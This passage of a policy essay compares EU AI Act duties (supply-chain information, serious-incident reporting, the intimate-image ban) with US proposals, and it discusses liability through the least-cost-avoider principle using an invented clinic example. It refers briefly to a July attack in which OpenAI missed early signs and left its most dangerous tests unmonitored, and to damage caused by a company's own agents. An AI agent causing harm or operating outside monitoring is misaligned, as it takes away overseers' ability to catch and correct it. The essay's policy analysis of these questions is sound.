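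Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and gave more time without fixing what she sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems. By contrast, the TÜV-Verband, a German testing association, warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a planned reform of device law could take medical devices out of the AI Act. The disagreement is partly about duplication. A second set of forms adds little if device inspectors already examine the same risk, but those inspectors may have less experience with a model that invents a missing detail.

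### Passing information along the chain

The tool's maker can't assess a model it knows nothing about. Once the high-risk rules apply, the maker and the model's supplier will need a written agreement on what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. This is close to the connection that McDermid and colleagues want. Regulators will be able to fine companies that don't comply. The exemption for suppliers of free, open-source tools doesn't cover general-purpose models. It is unclear how a small European company would get such an agreement from the developer of a model it had simply downloaded.

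If someone turns a general AI product into a high-risk one, the original maker normally has to share the product's known weaknesses and allow testing. The maker is exempt if it clearly states that customers must not use the product for high-risk purposes. This exemption is fair to a company whose customer ignores the warning, but it also lets a company avoid the duty by adding a sentence to its terms.

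Reporting duties are meant to send information back the other way. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection and accountability among their aims. Bluenote Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents* gives the reporting deadline as 15 days after the maker of a high-risk system becomes aware of an incident, or two days in some cases. For medical devices, this part of the Act covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and makers report injuries under device law. The clinic must tell the maker about a serious incident immediately, and then tell the authorities.

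The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the makers' reporting duty. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply yet, so the duty seems to cover no systems until December 2027 at the earliest. The separate duty for developers of the most capable models already applies.

Even that duty might not have covered most of the July attack. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they go on the market. That probably excludes the main model involved, though not GPT-5.6 Sol. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident also does little if its staff miss the early signs, as OpenAI's did.

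### A ban that covers both the model and its surroundings

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems meant for making sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable result and the company lacks adequate safeguards. The law lists refusal training as one possible safeguard, along with cleaning the training data, filtering, restrictions on use and detection of abuse. It also makes clear that the ban on images of children doesn't prevent legitimate red teaming to check whether a system complies.

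This rule deals sensibly with the problem that a model can't tell whether the person in a picture has consented. A company that offers a system intended for intimate images needs a reliable way, outside the model, to collect and show consent. A person or business that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if their purpose is to make the forbidden images.

### What the United States proposes

American proposals concentrate on the companies and their models. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These steps implement a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the auditors may start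 work before there is an agreed standard for judging those controls.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require a system of evaluations and give the government legal power to block dangerous models.

| Measure | What it adds | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | The company |
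| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations and power to block a model, but no binding federal safety standards | The model |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | The model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, liability for a model's unintended actions | The model and the company |

None of these measures, as described, gives the clinic any duties. Other American laws do cover particular uses, and the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices. The June 2026 export-control order on Claude Fable 5 instead restricted who could use the model.

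Rules for companies are the most relevant to the July attack. A good auditor could have asked why OpenAI monitored most of its internal coding agents but not its most dangerous tests. Requiring approval before release would not have helped, because OpenAI had not released the model, but the government evaluators in the proposed SAFE AI Act might have. Most of the proposal's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

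### Who should pay

Liability is fairly simple when a company's own agents cause the damage. The SAFE AI Act would cover this kind of case, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns one. Liability is harder to assign when the model is sound and someone misuses it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states were due to put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software as well as physical goods, but it makes companies pay only for defects, and a model that writes a good email for a criminal may not have one.

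*AI safety is not a model property* suggests that people keep treating safety as a property of the model partly because this would make liability easy to settle. A company would pay if its safety guarantee failed, and otherwise owe nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor think the question is much messier, and point to the "least cost avoider" principle from the economic study of law, which places responsibility on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

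Suppose an employee at the clinic invents patients with severe back pain, has the tool draft opioid prescriptions for them and sells the pills, causing €100,000 of harm a year. The notes look genuine, so the model has no good reason to refuse. The model's developer could train it never to draft opioid prescriptions, but that would hurt real patients everywhere. The clinic could compare prescriptions with appointments by hand for €20,000 a year, or the tool's maker could automate the comparison for €2,000. If each comparison prevented 90% of the harm, both would be worthwhile, but the maker's would be cheaper. Under the principle, the maker should pay if it left the comparison out.

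These figures are invented, and a court would rarely have such clear ones. The principle also applies to the doctor who approves 200 drafts a day. The doctor is easy to blame because they made the final decision, but the clinic could probably prevent more mistakes by giving doctors fewer drafts to review.

Phishing and hacking will often be easiest to address at the company that hosts the model, because it can examine many requests from the same account. Narayanan and Kapoor propose that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, though they don't expect this to be enough. They also think that developers, who profit from good uses of AI, have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of bad ones, but they see no legal tool that would enforce it.

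The least cost avoider may be someone who earned nothing from the model. If a criminal downloads a model and runs it privately, no host can monitor them, and the developer could have prevented this only by withholding the model from everyone. A hospital that the criminal attacks might be able to protect itself for much less. Under this principle, it would then have to pay for its own defence, even though it had no part in releasing the model.
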